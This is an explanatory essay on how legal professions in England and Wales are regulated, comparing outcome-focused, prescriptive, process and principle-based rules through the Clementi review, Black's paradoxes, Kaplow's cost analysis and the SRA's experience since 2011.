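# Outcome-Focused and Prescriptive Rules for Professional Conduct, and the Oversight of Self-Regulatory Bodies

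## Self-regulating professions, their overseers and the kinds of rule

Professional regulation covers who may practise an occupation such as law or medicine, what standards practitioners must meet, and what happens to those who fall short. Much of this work has traditionally belonged to self-regulatory bodies, which have roots in a profession or industry and set and enforce rules for their own members. Sir David Clementi (2004), in *Review of the Regulatory Framework for Legal Services in England and Wales*, split the work into five functions: entry standards and training, rule making, monitoring and enforcement, complaints, and discipline. A profession can keep all five or hand some to an outsider, and it can carry out any of them under supervision. Any regulator, whether or not it grew out of the profession, also has to choose between telling practitioners what result to achieve and telling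 them exactly what to do.

### Expertise, independence and self-interest

The usual case for letting a profession govern itself starts from its members' knowledge of the work. A client cannot easily tell whether a lawyer drafted a trust deed well, and the people who can are mostly other lawyers. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, similarly argue that decisions in industrial firms belong with those who know most about the risks and how to control them, and that people comply more readily with rules their own organisation wrote. Clementi likewise argued that lawyers are more likely to see rules of conduct as a help in raising standards than as an obstacle to avoid if rule making stays close to practitioners.

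Lawyers also defend self-regulation on the grounds of independence. They sue ministries and defend people the state prosecutes, so a government that could end a lawyer's career would have power over its opponents in court. Most of the lawyers' submissions to Clementi stressed this point, and he accepted it.

An old and simple objection to self-regulation is that a body that answers to its members will look after them. The general name for this problem is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves those it regulates instead of the public. Self-regulatory bodies are close to capture from the start, though state regulators can drift into it too. Clementi gave examples from the legal profession. In the mid-1990s the leadership of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, restricted the funds for handling complaints, and he found it hard to see this as anything but putting members'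 interests before the public's. The Bar Council, the equivalent body for barristers, fought to keep solicitors from appearing in the higher courts. Both bodies pressed the government for better legal aid fees while they had a duty to regulate in the public interest.

Many high street solicitors also complained that the Law Society had done too little for them when competitors entered their markets. In the White Paper that followed Clementi's review, the UK government reported that consumers "did not have confidence in self-regulation alone".

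### The Clementi report and the 2007 Act

Before Clementi, several separate supervisors already oversaw legal self-regulation in England and Wales, an arrangement the ombudsman for legal services had called a maze. The Master of the Rolls, a senior judge, oversaw many of the Law Society's functions. A government department oversaw much of the Bar Council's work, the Home Office oversaw the regulator of immigration advisers, and the Archbishop of Canterbury oversaw notaries under a statute of 1533.

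Clementi compared two main designs. Under Model A, a new public authority would take over all regulatory functions from the professional bodies and deal with lawyers directly. Under Model B, the professional bodies would keep those functions, and a new Legal Services Board (LSB) would oversee all the bodies. He chose a variant, Model B+, which also required each body to separate regulating its members from representing them. The Law Gazette, a trade paper for solicitors, reported that he called this "co-regulation".

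The case for Model A was that it would separate regulator from regulated more cleanly, make a single body responsible, and avoid the need to set up a new regulator whenever a new kind of legal service appeared. Clementi chose B+, but conceded that somebody starting from scratch, in a country without deep-rooted professional bodies, might well prefer Model A. Some of his reasons for B+ were matters of principle: independence from government, the commitment of practitioners, and room for different regulators to try different rules. Others were practical, since few jobs would have to move and the system would be less likely to lose experienced staff in the transition.

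He also faced an awkward precedent. British finance had tried a similar arrangement of many frontline bodies under an overseer, and Parliament had replaced it in 2000. He answered that the big banks and insurers had no real history of self-regulation to preserve, and that a failing law firm does not threaten the stability of the whole financial system as a failing bank may. The second point seems stronger. The first explains why lawyers would miss self-regulation more than bankers did, but it does not show that their clients would miss it.

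The scheme centred on separating regulation from representation. Clementi wrote that a regulatory body should put the public interest first and a representative body its members' interests, so one council cannot do both jobs honestly. The councils of the time resembled parliaments of the profession. The Law Society's had 105 members, five of them lay people, and the Bar's had about 120, none of them lay. Both bodies changed their chairman every year, so nobody held the office long enough to see through a difficult reform. In medicine, the two roles were already separate, with the General Medical Council regulating doctors and the British Medical Association representing them. Clementi accepted a lesser separation, in which a ring-fenced regulatory board would sit inside the existing body and the LSB could insist on full institutional separation if the ring-fencing failed.

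Parliament enacted the core of this in the *Legal Services Act 2007*, which obliges the LSB to make rules ensuring that a professional body's representative functions do not prejudice its regulatory ones, and that it takes regulatory decisions independently "so far as reasonably practicable". Each body must give its regulatory side the resources it reasonably needs, and the people on that side must be able to tell the LSB if they think somebody is undermining their independence. The LSB has no authority over representative work as such. The LSB and the bodies beneath it share nine statutory objectives, the most recent of which is the prevention of economic crime. They must also have regard to proportionality, which means that a rule or sanction should be no heavier than the risk it addresses.

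The result has three layers. The Ministry of Justice is at the top, and its minister, the Lord Chancellor, appoints the LSB's chair and most of its board. The LSB is the oversight regulator, a public body that supervises other regulators and can set them targets or direct, censure or fine them. The frontline regulators sit below the LSB and deal directly with professionals and firms. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors, the largest profession, and the Bar Standards Board regulates barristers. According to the Ministry of Justice's *The Legal Services Board Independent Public Bodies Review* (2026), the LSB oversees nine approved regulators, which together regulate over 197,000 lawyers.

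"Approved regulator" is a slightly confusing term because, for solicitors, it still legally means the Law Society, even though the SRA is ring-fenced from it. When the Legal Services Board issued directions in May 2025 about failures at the SRA, it addressed them to the Law Society "in respect of" the SRA.

This structure may not last, as the 2026 review recommended that the ministry develop a new framework by 2029 for the next Parliament to implement. The government is also preparing to move supervision of lawyers' anti-money-laundering controls from the professional bodies to the Financial Conduct Authority, a public regulator, according to Solicitors Journal's *The regulatory reset firms cannot ignore* (2026).

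### Four kinds of rule

An outcome-focused rule states the result a person or firm must achieve and lets them choose the method. A prescriptive rule states a specific act they must do or avoid. A process rule requires a firm to plan, document and review its own way of managing a risk. A principle is a broad standard of conduct, such as acting with integrity, that takes judgement to apply.

Coglianese and Lazer distinguish most of these kinds of rule by the stage at which a regulator intervenes. An organisation plans, then acts, then produces some effect on the world. Process rules, which they call "management-based", govern the planning, prescriptive rules the acting, and outcome-focused rules the effect. Their leading example of a process rule comes from the American meat industry. Government inspectors used to look at and smell carcasses, a method that does little against microbes. In 1996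 the US Department of Agriculture began to require each meat and poultry plant to work out where contamination could enter its production line, set its own limit at each of those points, monitor the limits and keep records. The department checked that each plant had set limits and was keeping to them.

Principles fit this scheme less well, because a person can show or lack integrity at any stage.

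A rule's precision is a separate matter from whether it is outcome-focused or prescriptive, though people often take the first to mean vague and the second to mean exact. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) shows this with two possible rules for plants beside railway tracks. One requires that vegetation "does not become a fire hazard or obstruct visibility", and the other that it "remains at least three feet away". Both rules state a result and let the railway choose how to achieve it. But anyone with a tape measure can check the three feet, whereas people can disagree about what counts as a fire hazard.

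### One duty in each form

Client money is money that a law firm holds for its clients, such as the payment for a house before it goes to the seller, or damages before they go to an injured person. The firm should keep this money safe, and a regulator could write that duty in any of the following ways.

| Kind of rule | The duty | What it leaves to the firm | What an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|---|
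| Outcome-focused | Keep client money safe, so that every client can have what is due to them on demand. | The whole method: which accounts, which controls, how often to check | Whether the money is all there on the day |
| Prescriptive | Hold client money in a separate account with "client" in its name. Compare the bank balance with the ledgers every five weeks, and have a manager sign the result. | Very little | The name on the account, the dates, the signatures |
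| Process | Write down how client money could go missing in your firm, adopt controls against each risk, and review them yearly. | The list of risks and the choice of controls | Whether the plan suits the firm, and whether staff follow it |
| Principle | Act with integrity when you handle client money. | What integrity demands in the case at hand | Little in advance; mostly conduct, after the event |

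Each version of the rule can miss problems. Under the outcome-focused rule, a regulator cannot tell a careful firm from a lucky one until money disappears. Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead argue that outcome rules work most easily when the outcome can be measured directly, as with smoke from a chimney, and are harder to run when the harm is rare and severe, because the regulator has to predict performance instead of observing it. Client money falls between these cases. An inspector can check the balance on any day, but large thefts are rare, and a thief has good reason to falsify the figures.

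The distance between the result a rule requires and the harm it is meant to prevent also matters. A rule that no client ever loses money gives the firm great freedom but leaves an inspector almost nothing to check before a loss occurs. A rule that the client account always covers what the firm owes its clients still sets an outcome, but an inspector can test compliance at any time.

The prescriptive version is easy to inspect. Some firms, especially small ones, may also prefer it because it spares them the expense of working out their own method. But a signed reconciliation (the comparison of bank balance and ledgers) proves only that somebody signed it. The process version is the hardest to inspect, because the inspector must judge whether a plan is good, and Coglianese and Lazer admit that what counts as good management is often ambiguous.

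### Mixed rulebooks, and the separate question of who enforces them

Regulators rarely use only one kind of rule from that table. The SRA's 2011 Accounts Rules opened with an outcome, "to keep client money safe", and then set out detailed requirements. Its current Accounts Rules contain nearly all the prescriptive requirements above, including the five-week reconciliation and the word "client" in the account name. An introduction, which is formally not part of the rules, adds a process element: firms need systems and controls that suit the nature and volume of their clients' transactions. A single sentence can also combine kinds of rule. The requirement that a firm pay client money into a client account "promptly" attaches an open standard to a specific act.

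The rules also require most firms that hold client money to obtain a yearly report from an outside accountant. At present, firms have to send the report to the SRA only if the accountant finds breaches that put money at risk. The SRA announced in 2026 that, from April 2027, all firms holding client money will have to submit their reports, according to Mondaq's *The SRA's COLP And COFA Reforms* (2026).

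Cunningham (2007), in *A Prescription to Retire the Rhetoric of "Principles-Based Systems" in Corporate Law*, argues that the labels "rules-based" and "principles-based" describe single provisions well enough but not whole regulatory systems.

The wording of the rules also doesn't determine how a regulator behaves. Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, distinguishes regimes that have principles in the rulebook from regimes that operate in a principles-based way, and notes that either can exist without the other. British Columbia's securities regulator rewrote its law around principles in 2004. The bill received Royal Assent but had not come into force when Black wrote, and the regulator had changed its working methods anyway.

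A profession or an outside regulator can enforce any kind of rule. A profession can write detailed prescriptions for itself, as the legal bodies did with the restrictive practice rules that troubled Clementi. A statutory regulator with no roots in a profession can rely on principles. The best-known example was the Financial Services Authority, which then regulated British finance, although by Black's account its handbook still ran to several thousand pages. Under the American meat rules, private firms wrote plans and government inspectors checked them. Coglianese and Lazer note that other scholars call this sort of arrangement "enforced self-regulation". The term can be confusing, because "self" refers to the individual firm, and no profession or trade body need be involved.

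The two choices affect each other. An inspector has little room to favour anyone when checking dates and signatures, but much more when deciding whether money was "safe" or whether a partner acted with integrity. The looser the rule, the more the decision depends on whose side the enforcer is on.

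## The case for outcome-focused rules and the case against

Most arguments for outcome-focused rules are complaints about detailed rules, and most arguments against them are complaints about vagueness. But a regulator can state an outcome precisely, as the rule about railway vegetation showed. Much of the literature also treats broad outcomes and broad principles together as "principles-based regulation". Some of the arguments below are therefore about whether to regulate results or methods, while others are only about how exact the wording should be.

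### What goes wrong with detailed rules

A detailed rule can be over-inclusive, catching harmless conduct, or under-inclusive, missing harmful conduct. The requirement to reconcile client accounts every five weeks is probably both. A sole practitioner who holds one deposit for a year has to repeat the same comparison about ten times even though nothing has changed. A large firm that handles house purchases moves money all day and could lose track of a great deal of it in five weeks while still complying with the rule.

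Black gives the example of a regulator that wants brokers to treat customers fairly, and so requires them to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. Some customers would do better if the broker spread the order over a longer period, and the size of an order is a poor guide to which customers need protection. A broker can also avoid the deadline by bundling several small orders into one large one. This is creative compliance, which means obeying the form of a rule while avoiding its substance. The regulator can add definitions and exceptions, but any list leaves gaps that the broker can look for. Bundling orders would not get a broker around a duty to treat customers fairly, because that wording already states the purpose.

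Detailed rules also cover only the problems that somebody foresaw. Five traders in Citigroup's London office developed a program that placed sell orders for government bonds across several European markets at once. By Black's account, they sold €12.9 billion of bonds within seconds, bought back €3.8 billion at lower prices and disrupted a number of markets for several days. They had broken no specific rule, because nobody had imagined the strategy. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) relied on two of its general principles, one about care and diligence and the other about organising a firm's affairs and managing its risks. It fined Citigroup £4 million and made the bank give up £9.96 million in profits.

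The Citigroup case is good evidence for having some principles in a rulebook, but it does not show that the FSA could have done without its detailed rules, and Black does not claim this. She recommends a tiered rulebook, in which principles cover situations that fall between the detailed rules, and the detailed rules settle some of the questions the principles leave open.

The FSA also argued that a large volume of detail makes firms focus on the letter of the rules, which critics call box-ticking. This seems right, since a compliance officer with thousands of pages to read has little time to consider their purpose. The FSA's argument that detailed rules had failed to stop firms misselling financial products is weaker, because principles might have failed too. The financial crisis soon tested the principles-based approach. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*,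 wrote that the crisis badly damaged the approach's reputation, but that detailed rules "did not fare much better".

The argument from variety is stronger, at least in the professions. A solicitor who works alone writing wills and a firm with offices in several countries may answer to the same regulator. A method that suits one can be useless to the other, but the same outcome can apply to both. However, most regulators also have one rulebook for firms that differ in how willing they are to comply, and here detailed rules have the advantage. Black, citing the legal scholar Robert Baldwin, says principles work well with firms that know what they should do and are inclined to do it, because the regulator can negotiate with them. Firms that neither know nor care are easier to deal with under a "bright-line" rule, a single exact test such as a speed limit, because an official can point to it.

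### Certainty, fair notice and equal treatment

Lawyers usually defend detailed rules by arguing that they provide certainty. A solicitor who must put the word "client" in the name of an account knows what to do and can tell when it is done. Black accepts that fairly precise rules help people reach a shared understanding, but she denies that more precision always brings more certainty. Beyond some point, extra detail creates gaps and inconsistencies that make readers less sure how the rules apply to them. In her view, a rule is certain when the regulator, the firms and the tribunals read it the same way. The argument from certainty therefore supports short, exact rules much better than it supports a long rulebook.

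Fair notice is a related but more serious concern. People should be able to find out what the law forbids before being punished for it, and critics say that principles let a regulator decide afterwards what was forbidden. The Citigroup case gives some support to this criticism, because the bank paid a large fine for something that no specific rule prohibited. The FSA's handbook reduced the problem by requiring the regulator to show that a firm had been at fault before punishing a breach of principle. That protects people who made an honest and reasonable mistake about what a principle meant. This protection matters more in the professions than in banking, because a solicitor or doctor who misreads a principle can lose their livelihood.

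Equal treatment is a weaker argument for detailed rules than it seems. Exact tests leave inspectors less room for favouritism, but the regulator still decides which late reconciliations to pursue, and it can do so unequally. Detailed rules also treat firms in very different positions alike, which isn't obviously fair.

Detailed rules have a clearer advantage in the cost of enforcement. A firm has little to dispute when compliance depends on a date or a signature. Under a broad standard, the regulator has to establish what the standard required in the circumstances before it can show a breach, and a well-funded firm can contest both points.

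The two sides disagree about whether outcome-focused rules suit small firms. The FSA said that principles were more accessible to them than "a bewildering mass of detailed requirements". Critics usually reply that a small firm cannot afford the advice it needs to turn a principle into a procedure. Both claims can be true, because a principle can be quick to read but hard to apply. Black notes that a principle with only one condition can be as complex to apply as a detailed rule, since so many facts may bear on it.

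Before the SRA moved to outcomes, the Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, raised a similar worry. According to Legal Futures' *BSB fires warning shot over SRA regulation*, it said that outcomes might be too vague for some situations without some binding rules behind them, and that "simplification" could turn into a watering down. The SRA had said that it would keep detailed rules where consumers needed them. Another solution is a safe harbour, a detailed procedure that counts as compliance but that firms don't have to follow. This would help small firms most, but cautious larger firms may follow it too and make little use of their freedom to choose another method.

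### Kaplow's cost comparison

The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow treated much of this dispute as a question of cost. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) defined rules as laws whose content is set before people act, and standards as laws whose content is set only afterwards, when somebody decides a case. "Within 14 days" is a rule in this sense and "promptly" is a standard. A precise outcome would also count as a rule, so his comparison is about exactness and does not settle whether a regulator should prescribe results or methods.

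Somebody has to work out what the law should require in either case. With a rule, the regulator does so once, in advance, and pays for the research and drafting. With a standard, each firm that needs to know pays for advice on what the regulator is likely to decide, and the regulator or a tribunal has to work out the answer when a dispute arises. The detailed rule is worth its extra cost when

ΔD < Σ (aᵢ + jᵢ)

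where ΔD is the extra cost of drafting the rule instead of the standard. The sum runs over every occasion on which somebody has to apply the law. On each occasion, aᵢ is the amount that the rule saves in advice and jᵢ is the amount that it saves in adjudication, which is zero if there is no dispute.

Suppose a profession has 6,000 firms, and its regulator must decide how soon a firm has to return money left over at the end of a client's case. The regulator can require firms to return it "promptly" or set a deadline in days. The figures are invented.

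| Cost | "Promptly" | Deadline in days | Effect of choosing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting, once | £50,000 | £750,000 | £700,000 more |
| Advice to 1,500 firms a year | £750,000 (£500 each) | £150,000 (£100 each) | £600,000 less a year |
| Deciding 40 disputes a year | £480,000 (£12,000 each) | £180,000 (£4,500 each) | £300,000 less a year |

The deadline saves £900,000 a year, so it recovers its extra £700,000 cost in a little over nine months. That payback time depends heavily on how often the question comes up. If only 15 firms a year needed advice and a dispute arose every other year, the deadline would save £9,750 a year and take about 72 years to pay for itself. Whether the deadline is worth its cost also depends on how long the rule lasts. If the regulator had to rewrite it every six months at the same extra cost, it would spend £1.4 million a year to save £900,000. By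 this formula, the complaint that detailed rules date quickly matters only if a rule expires before it has paid for itself.

The calculation leaves out the cost of applying a rule to firms it doesn't suit. Suppose one firm in ten deals mainly with the estates of people who have died, where tracing the heirs often takes months. If a fixed deadline costs each of these 600 firms £2,000 a year in pointless work, the total of £1.2 million exceeds the whole saving. But Kaplow distinguished when a law gets its content from how detailed it is, and the regulator could write an exception for estates. If the exception added £100,000 to the drafting and £50 to each firm's advice, the rule would still pay for itself in just under a year. People who complain that rules are crude are often comparing a simple rule with a standard that a careful judge applies to all the facts.

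Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to follow a rule than a standard, because it costs them less to find out what the rule requires. In the example, 4,500 firms take no advice in a given year. Some of them have no leftover money to return, but others are presumably guessing, and they are more likely to get it right if they can look up a number.

The formula adds up costs without accounting for who pays them. The regulator pays for drafting and firms pay for advice, so a regulator with a tight budget can save money by writing vague rules and leaving 1,500 firms to buy the same advice separately. That £500 is also a greater burden for a sole practitioner than for a firm with its own compliance staff.

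A harder problem is that a regulator sometimes can't discover the right answer however much it spends on research, though the comparison assumes it can. In *From Principles to Rules*, a chapter on regulating advanced AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue that principles are often more suitable when a regulator is unsure what conduct would best serve its aim. They add that the right degree of detail can vary between requirements and change over time.

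### Black's paradoxes

A standard may become less costly to apply over time, because standards tend to acquire detail. A firm that applies a broad principle faces what Black calls "interpretive risk", the risk that the regulator will disagree with its reading, so it will press the regulator for more specific guidance. Each piece of guidance the regulator issues makes the principle more like a detailed rule. Black argues that principles will not survive if the regulator punishes every breach, because firms will need and demand clear boundaries. She also adopts the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer's idea that regulators "round off" the hard corners of rules and "sharpen" the soft edges of principles.

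Black identified seven paradoxes of principles-based regulation, each pairing a benefit with a tendency that undermines it. The first, on interpretation, is that a principle can tell a senior manager more clearly what the regulator wants while being harder for a lawyer to interpret. The second, on communication, is that a principle can convey the purpose of a rule but hinder communication for other reasons. Black thinks lawyers resist principles partly because they learned to read contracts literally, whereas regulators read principles by their purpose.

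In the paradoxes of compliance and enforcement, freedom can lead to caution. Principles let firms invent better ways of complying, but a firm that does not know what enforcers will accept may choose the most conservative method. Regulators also gain freedom but can use it timidly, particularly when politicians give little support to tough enforcement.

Principles give a firm's compliance staff more responsibility, because they have to work out what the principles require. Strong compliance departments can benefit from this, but weak ones may be overwhelmed, and Black cites research suggesting that compliance was the least developed part of financial firms' internal controls. Principles also create an ethical paradox. They are supposed to encourage people to think about what is right, but they also require a firm to decide which compliance risks deserve its attention, and this calculation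 can stunt the ethical culture the principles were meant to encourage.

The last paradox is about trust. Principles work only if firms trust the regulator to apply them predictably and the regulator trusts firms to aim beyond the minimum. Supporters hope that principles will create this relationship, but on Black's account its main elements must already exist. A self-regulating profession may be better placed to meet this condition than a bank and its supervisor, since the regulator and the regulated share training and vocabulary. But an outsider could reasonably see the same closeness as a sign of regulatory capture.

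These arguments are mostly about how people are likely to behave, and Black based them largely on one regulator, the FSA. She warned that the FSA was unusual because it had extensive enforcement powers of its own and the courts played little part. She also said that detailed rules may not avoid the same paradoxes. Still, the compliance paradox seems especially likely to apply to the professions, because a solicitor who risks being struck off has even more reason than a bank to choose the conservative method.

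### When the regulator cannot measure the outcome

Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead stress that an outcome-focused rule needs an outcome the regulator can measure or reliably predict, a condition that much of the argument about principles overlooks. The Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the ten bodies that regulate health professionals in the UK and social workers in England, sets the same condition for regulators' own aims. Its *Right-touch regulation* (2025) advises that an outcome should be "both tangible and measurable".

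Many of the outcomes that matter most in professional work fail this test. Legal regulation exists partly to ensure that clients get sound advice, but a client with a badly drafted will is unlikely to notice, and the people harmed by it may find out only decades later. Counting complaints would measure how often clients are unhappy, but would miss clients who are satisfied because they don't know their will is defective.

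A precise target is as open to creative compliance as a detailed rule. Black points to studies of hospitals and other public services that manipulated their figures or their conduct to meet central government targets. Qualitative outcomes, such as acting in the client's best interests, are harder to game but also harder to check. A regulator that wants to intervene before harm occurs therefore needs an outcome that is measurable, closely tied to the harm, and hard for the firm to fake. The balance of a client account meets these conditions only if the inspector gets the figure from the bank and independently checks how much the firm owes its clients.

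When a regulator cannot measure the outcome, its choice of rule depends on how much it knows and how similar the firms are. If the firms do much the same work and somebody knows a method that prevents the harm, the regulator can prescribe that method. Rules requiring separate client accounts roughly fit this case. If the firms differ so much that any single method would be wrong for many of them, Coglianese and Lazer recommend process rules. These rules give inspectors something to examine before any harm has occurred, as they did in the American meat plants.

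Process rules leave the measurement problem unsolved. An inspector can confirm that a plan exists and that staff follow it, but not whether it prevents harm, which the regulator could not measure in the first place. A firm can also write an impressive plan for the inspector and then ignore it, which is another form of creative compliance. Process rules also rely on the firm's compliance staff in the way that worried Black. Regulators use them in these conditions because the alternatives are worse, and they work best where an inspector has the expertise to challenge the plan.

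### Proportionality and right-touch regulation

English law requires legal regulators to consider how heavy their regulation should be, but it does not specify which kind of rule they should write. Section 28 of the Legal Services Act requires frontline regulators to have regard to the principle that regulation should be "transparent, accountable, proportionate, consistent and targeted only at cases in which action is ...", as quoted in JMW Solicitors' *Does A Professional Mistake Justify An SRA Investigation?* (2026). Regulators must therefore take this principle into account, but the duty leaves much to their judgement.

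The law firm JMW Solicitors describes acting for a solicitor who had certified that they witnessed a signature when the signer was not in the room. The solicitor's employer reported this to the SRA. The SRA investigates only if there may have been a breach, the breach would be serious enough to lead to action if proved, and it could be proved. In this case, it accepted that the false certificate might engage its principles on public trust and integrity, but decided that the evidence pointed to a misunderstanding and did not justify an investigation.

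Other solicitors have received serious sanctions from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal for false witnessing. JMW says the outcome depends on factors such as whether the solicitor knew the certificate was untrue, repeated the conduct or concealed it. The SRA also considers how clear the requirement was, which partly answers the worry about fair notice. A proportionate regulator can therefore drop one case and prosecute another that looks much the same on paper. JMW has an interest in emphasising the lenient outcomes, but its account includes the severe ones too.

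The fullest British statement of proportionality is the Professional Standards Authority's guide to "right-touch regulation" in health care, revised in October 2025 for the first time in ten years. The guide compares regulation to a set of scales, with the risk of harm on one side and the regulator adding force to the other until they balance. Too little force is ineffective, and anything beyond the balancing point is wasted, or even harmful if it gives people false confidence or makes services harder to provide. Balance means an acceptable level of assurance, not zero risk, and the regulator has to explain how it chose that level.

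The guide sets out a series of questions to help regulators find the balance. A regulator should first establish whether the problem involves a risk of harm, who is affected and whether somebody closer to the problem can deal with it. It should then assess how large the risk is, what causes it and whether anyone already manages it. It should look for a regulatory solution only after these steps, then check for side effects and, once the measure is in place, review whether it works. The guide leans towards outcome-focused rules, because it also says that regulators should keep requirements simple and should not try to foresee every circumstance. The Authority, which produced the guide, has taken the same approach in its own work. According to CLEAR's *Aligning Expectations and Focusing on Outcomes* (2026), a podcast from an association of professional regulators, the Authority has developed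 a single set of "outcome-focused standards" for the statutory regulators and voluntary registers that it checks.

However, a prescriptive rule can be more proportionate than an outcome-focused one when it is exact, inexpensive and the least burdensome way to control a risk. For example, requiring a firm to include the word "client" in the name of a client account costs it almost nothing, and the bank can see whose money it is.

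The Authority's proportionate, or "right-touch", approach may lead to more regulation or less, depending on the risk. The Authority distinguishes it from "light-touch" regulation, which it describes as cutting the burden on the regulated at the expense of other considerations. The guide describes three lines of defence: the professionalism of the people doing the work, the controls inside their organisation, and outside bodies such as regulators. The first two should normally manage most of the risk. But if a law firm's sole owner holds millions of pounds of clients' money, also runs the accounts, and is dishonest, the first two both fail because they depend on the same person. Since the potential loss is large and nobody inside the firm can prevent it, the Authority's own reasoning implies that a regulator should supervise such a firm very closely, including through unannounced checks and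 direct access to bank records.

The approach does lean against new regulation, however. The Authority says that right-touch regulation has no predetermined outcome, but it also calls regulation a last resort, and in its decision diagram five end points lead away from new regulation and one leads towards it. This may be sensible for a public body whose critics often accuse regulators of doing too much, but it means that whoever wants to act must prove the need. That is hardest for rare and severe harms, since a regulator may have few past cases from which to estimate the risk. The Authority acknowledges that poor data can produce false assurance and tells regulators to use the best evidence available. If the data come mostly from the firms themselves, the level of regulation can appear to match the risk until money has been lost.

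## How outcome-focused rules work for solicitors in England and Wales

The SRA moved solicitors from a detailed code to outcome-focused rules on 6 October 2011 and rewrote those rules in November 2019. In the fifteen years since the 2011 change, the functions of the detailed code have passed to guidance, compliance officers inside firms, supervisors, and the SRA's decisions about which breaches to pursue.

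### From 290 pages to 36

Replying to a critic of the change in *Right to reply*, Antony Townsend (2013), then the SRA's chief executive, wrote that the old Code of Conduct ran to 290 pages and the new one to 36. His comparison covers only the code, and the SRA's Handbook also contained the Accounts Rules and other requirements.

The 2011 code began with ten broad principles. Below them were mandatory outcomes, and below those were "indicative behaviours", non-binding examples of conduct that tended to show whether a solicitor had achieved an outcome. One outcome required the service to clients to be "competent, delivered in a timely manner" and suited to their needs and circumstances.

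The 2019 Standards and Regulations replaced this code with two shorter ones, for individuals and for firms, and dropped the indicative behaviours. The duty hardly changed. The code for individuals requires a service that is "competent and delivered in a timely manner". But the code no longer included examples of what "timely" meant, so a solicitor who was unsure had to find separate guidance or decide alone.

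The old rule on supervision is a clearer example of what the SRA cut. Every firm once needed a solicitor who had qualified at least three years earlier and had completed 12 hours of management training. The SRA found that solicitors widely misunderstood the rule, which did not directly test whether the person could supervise. Firms now need one manager or employee with three years in practice, and the training requirement has gone, according to the Centre for Strategy & Evaluation Services' *Standards and Regulations* (2021), the first of two evaluations that the SRA commissioned. The remaining requirement is still prescriptive, and years in practice are no better a test of whether someone can supervise than hours of training were.

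The Law Society objected mostly to how the SRA was making the 2011 change. Its president, Robert Heslett, said the concept might benefit solicitors and consumers, but he was concerned about a "very ambitious" timetable, undisclosed costs and the burden on firms, as Legal Futures' *SRA unveils roadmap to outcomes-focused regulation* reported in 2010. He also said much depended on how enforcement would work. The SRA's chairman, Charles Plant, said the new approach was not light-touch regulation and firms that failed in their responsibilities would face tough sanctions.

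The Bar Standards Board's worry about vagueness was more fundamental, and many solicitors shared it even though the SRA had promised to keep some detailed rules. They hoped for detailed guidance on the principles, but the SRA declined to write it. A comment piece in the Law Society Gazette supported the SRA, pointing out that lawyers already argued endlessly about the meaning of the existing rules. This is a fair criticism of the old code, but it does not show that a shorter one would cause fewer arguments.

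The Law Society and the LSB later commissioned research that criticised the new system as "a heavy-handed regulatory structure" that the SRA had chosen to create. According to Legal Futures' *SRA dismisses questions over need for OFR*, the SRA replied that the LSB itself required regulators to adopt outcomes-focused regulation (OFR). The SRA also argued that "one size fits all" rules served neither firms nor consumers.

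### Guidance and compliance officers

The SRA initially resisted issuing guidance but soon began to do so. The SRA's *Standards and Regulations* (2024), the report of the second evaluation, describes its guidance on acting with integrity, for example, which explains that the SRA may take action over conduct unconnected with a solicitor's work if it is serious enough. Few people would infer this from the word "integrity". Black predicted that broad principles would acquire detail in this way.

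In the first evaluation, 57% of practising solicitors called the SRA's tools and guidance helpful and 20% called them unhelpful. One solicitor who rang the SRA's ethics helpline about a possible conflict of interest told the evaluators that she wanted a definite answer but was given different possible interpretations. This is only one call, but it illustrates a difficulty for the helpline, because giving the same definite answer to everyone who asks would more or less create a rule.

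Each firm has a compliance officer for legal practice (COLP), who is responsible for compliance with the rules in general, and a compliance officer for finance and administration (COFA), who is responsible for compliance with the Accounts Rules. One person can hold both posts. These officers and any staff they have turn outcomes into procedures that colleagues can follow. One large firm gave all 1,000 of its staff a 45-minute presentation on the 2019 reforms and then a 45-minute training session. Solicitors in regulated firms were more likely than in-house lawyers to know that the new rules had replaced the Handbook, and the evaluators' interviews suggest that support from COLPs was part of the reason.

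In-house lawyers without that support had a different reason to like the reforms. One had found the old Handbook daunting and was pleased that the code for individuals was short enough to read in full.

Compliance officers are also supposed to report serious problems. The SRA requires all solicitors and firms to report facts that they reasonably believe could amount to a serious breach. In a small firm, however, the owner may be both the COLP and the COFA, and would then have to report their own breaches.

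### How a report becomes an investigation

The SRA decides whether to open an investigation using its three-stage Assessment Threshold Test, which covers breach, seriousness and proof. The false witness certificate described by JMW Solicitors illustrates the stages. At the first stage, the SRA needs only an allegation that raises a question of wrongdoing, and a solicitor who certifies something untrue may have failed to "act with integrity". Seriousness, the second stage, depends on facts that the integrity principle does not mention, such as whether anyone lost or gained money and whether a properly signed document replaced the faulty one. The SRA closed this report at the second stage because the evidence suggested a misunderstanding.

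An email showing that the solicitor knew the certificate was untrue would probably have changed the result, because it would have made the breach look much more serious and helped to prove it. If the solicitor had instead insisted that the signer was in the room, and the signer had since died, the SRA might have had a serious allegation that it could not prove.

Proof can be particularly difficult in legal work. Mondaq's *Lawyers Liability & Regulatory Update* reports that in 2026 the High Court decided that section 44B of the Solicitors Act 1974, which lets the SRA demand documents, does not cover material protected by legal professional privilege. A lawyer's confidential advice to a client is normally privileged, so the SRA may be unable to use this power to obtain the documents that would best show whether the advice was competent.

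Most reports do not pass the test. In the six months to April 2026, the SRA reviewed 8,955 reports of potential misconduct and referred 1,322 for investigation, or about 15%, according to its *New data reveals significant rise in reports and investigations* (2026). In the same months a year earlier, it referred 1,479 out of 7,034, or 21%. These shares are approximate because staff may have referred some reports that arrived in an earlier period.

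What a broad duty means in practice therefore depends heavily on how the SRA judges seriousness. The SRA explains its approach in its enforcement strategy, but at the time of the first evaluation only 16% of practising solicitors, and 25% of COLPs and COFAs, said they had had reason to familiarise themselves with it. Two years later, the figures were 21% and 26%. A body representing the profession told the evaluators that most solicitors relied on "urban myths" about enforcement. Much of what the SRA used to put in the codes is no longer there, so solicitors need to read other SRA material as well.

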